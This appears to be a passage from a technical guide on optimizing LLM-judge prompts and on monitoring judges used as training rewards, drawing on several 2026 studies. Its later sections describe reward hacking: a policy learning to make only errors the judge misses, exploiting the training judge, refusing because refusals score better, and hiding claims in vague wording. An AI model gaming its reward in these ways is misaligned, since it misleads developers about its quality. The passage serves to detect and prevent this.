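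Kim and colleagues used an optimizer called GEPA to improve Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for checking references. Balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 80.0% on the examples that guided the search, but only from 70.2% to 76.1% on new ones. The new prompt cut the false-alarm rate from 47% to 22%, but also lowered the share of false references caught from 87% to 75%. Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed the optimized Haiku even with the original prompt, catching 90% of false references with a false-alarm rate of 21%, so choosing a stronger model helped more than optimizing the weaker model's prompt.

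*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) optimized the prompt of the model being judged, and its score gain also shrank, from 0.20 on the validation questions to about 0.09 on new ones. Small test sets make such losses hard to see. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that optimization raised a judge's agreement with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86, but it used 20 samples for optimization and only 10 for testing.

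Optimizing a judge prompt for several criteria at once is harder. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) optimized prompts for a small Qwen judge that rated summaries on four qualities. In 6 of 10 set-ups, no later prompt beat the starting prompt, which told the judge little more than to rate from 1 to 5. Prompts optimized and used separately for each quality had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.305. Combining the best instructions for each quality in one prompt lowered this to 0.220, below the starting prompt's 0.284. For claim-level judging, this is a reason to optimize extraction and labelling separately and to test them again before merging them into one call.

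A prompt optimizer can also worsen behavior that its score doesn't measure. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) found that optimized prompts moved away from a required output format towards open reasoning, which caused failures when the output limit was tight. It cites earlier work in which prompts grew to up to 14.7 times their original length. A judge's optimization score should therefore account for unreadable outputs, and the developer should check the final prompt for memorized answers.

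The benefit of optimizing a judge prompt may not last if the material being judged changes. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had judges rate chatbot conversations, then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad ones. Before the change, one optimization method had cut GPT-5.4-nano's error by 58% compared with the original prompt. Right after the change, the error was 12% higher than with the original prompt, and after further optimization it was 25% lower. No optimizer was best for both judge models they tested. These results also assume immediate and correct human scores for every conversation, which few developers have.

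### Watching the judge during training

Unlike a judge used for evaluation, a judge used as a reward changes which errors the model makes, so testing its prompt before training is not enough. Accuracy on that test also doesn't reliably predict which prompt will train the better model. Before a long training run, a developer can do a short run with each candidate prompt and have a separate grader compare the resulting models.

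**Evaluating with a different judge** shows whether the improvement is specific to the training judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* by optimizing the prompts of models that answered law exam questions. When DeepSeek-V3, a strict judge, guided the changes, Qwen3-32B's answers gained 2.8 points when scored by DeepSeek-V3 but only 1.0 when scored by a more lenient judge. When the lenient judge guided them, the gains were 4.2 and 3.5 points. The second judge should come from a different model family and preferably use a different method, such as judging whole answers. Two judges can still miss the same errors, so their agreement doesn't replace human checks.

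**Human checks** should focus on high-reward answers, because training reinforces those. Suppose half of the policy's answers contain one false claim, and the judge accepts every true claim but misses a fifth of the false ones. Out of 100 answers, 50 flawless ones and 10 flawed ones get full marks, so one in six top-scoring answers contains an error. If the policy learns to make only the errors the judge misses, that share could rise to one in two, with every answer getting full marks. Reviewers can track the share by reading a sample of top-scoring answers at regular intervals. They also need to read a random sample of the other answers to find good ones that the judge wrongly rejected.

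**Other measurements** can reveal a problem between human checks:

| What happens as the reward rises | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Answers get longer, with more claims but less relevance | Filler |
| Supported claims fall along with unsupported ones | The policy is leaving out facts it knows |
| Refusals rise on questions it used to answer correctly | Refusing pays better than trying |
| Length stays the same but the number of claims falls | Vague statements that the extractor skips |
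| The second judge's score stays flat | The policy is exploiting the training judge |

The developer should record these figures for the untrained model first and keep the evaluation judge and its extractor fixed throughout training. If human checks lead the developer to revise the training judge's prompt, the new version should take effect between training steps, so that the judge uses the same prompt for every answer in a rollout group. Rewards from before and after the revision are not comparable, so the developer can tell whether the policy is still improving only from the fixed evaluation judge's scores.
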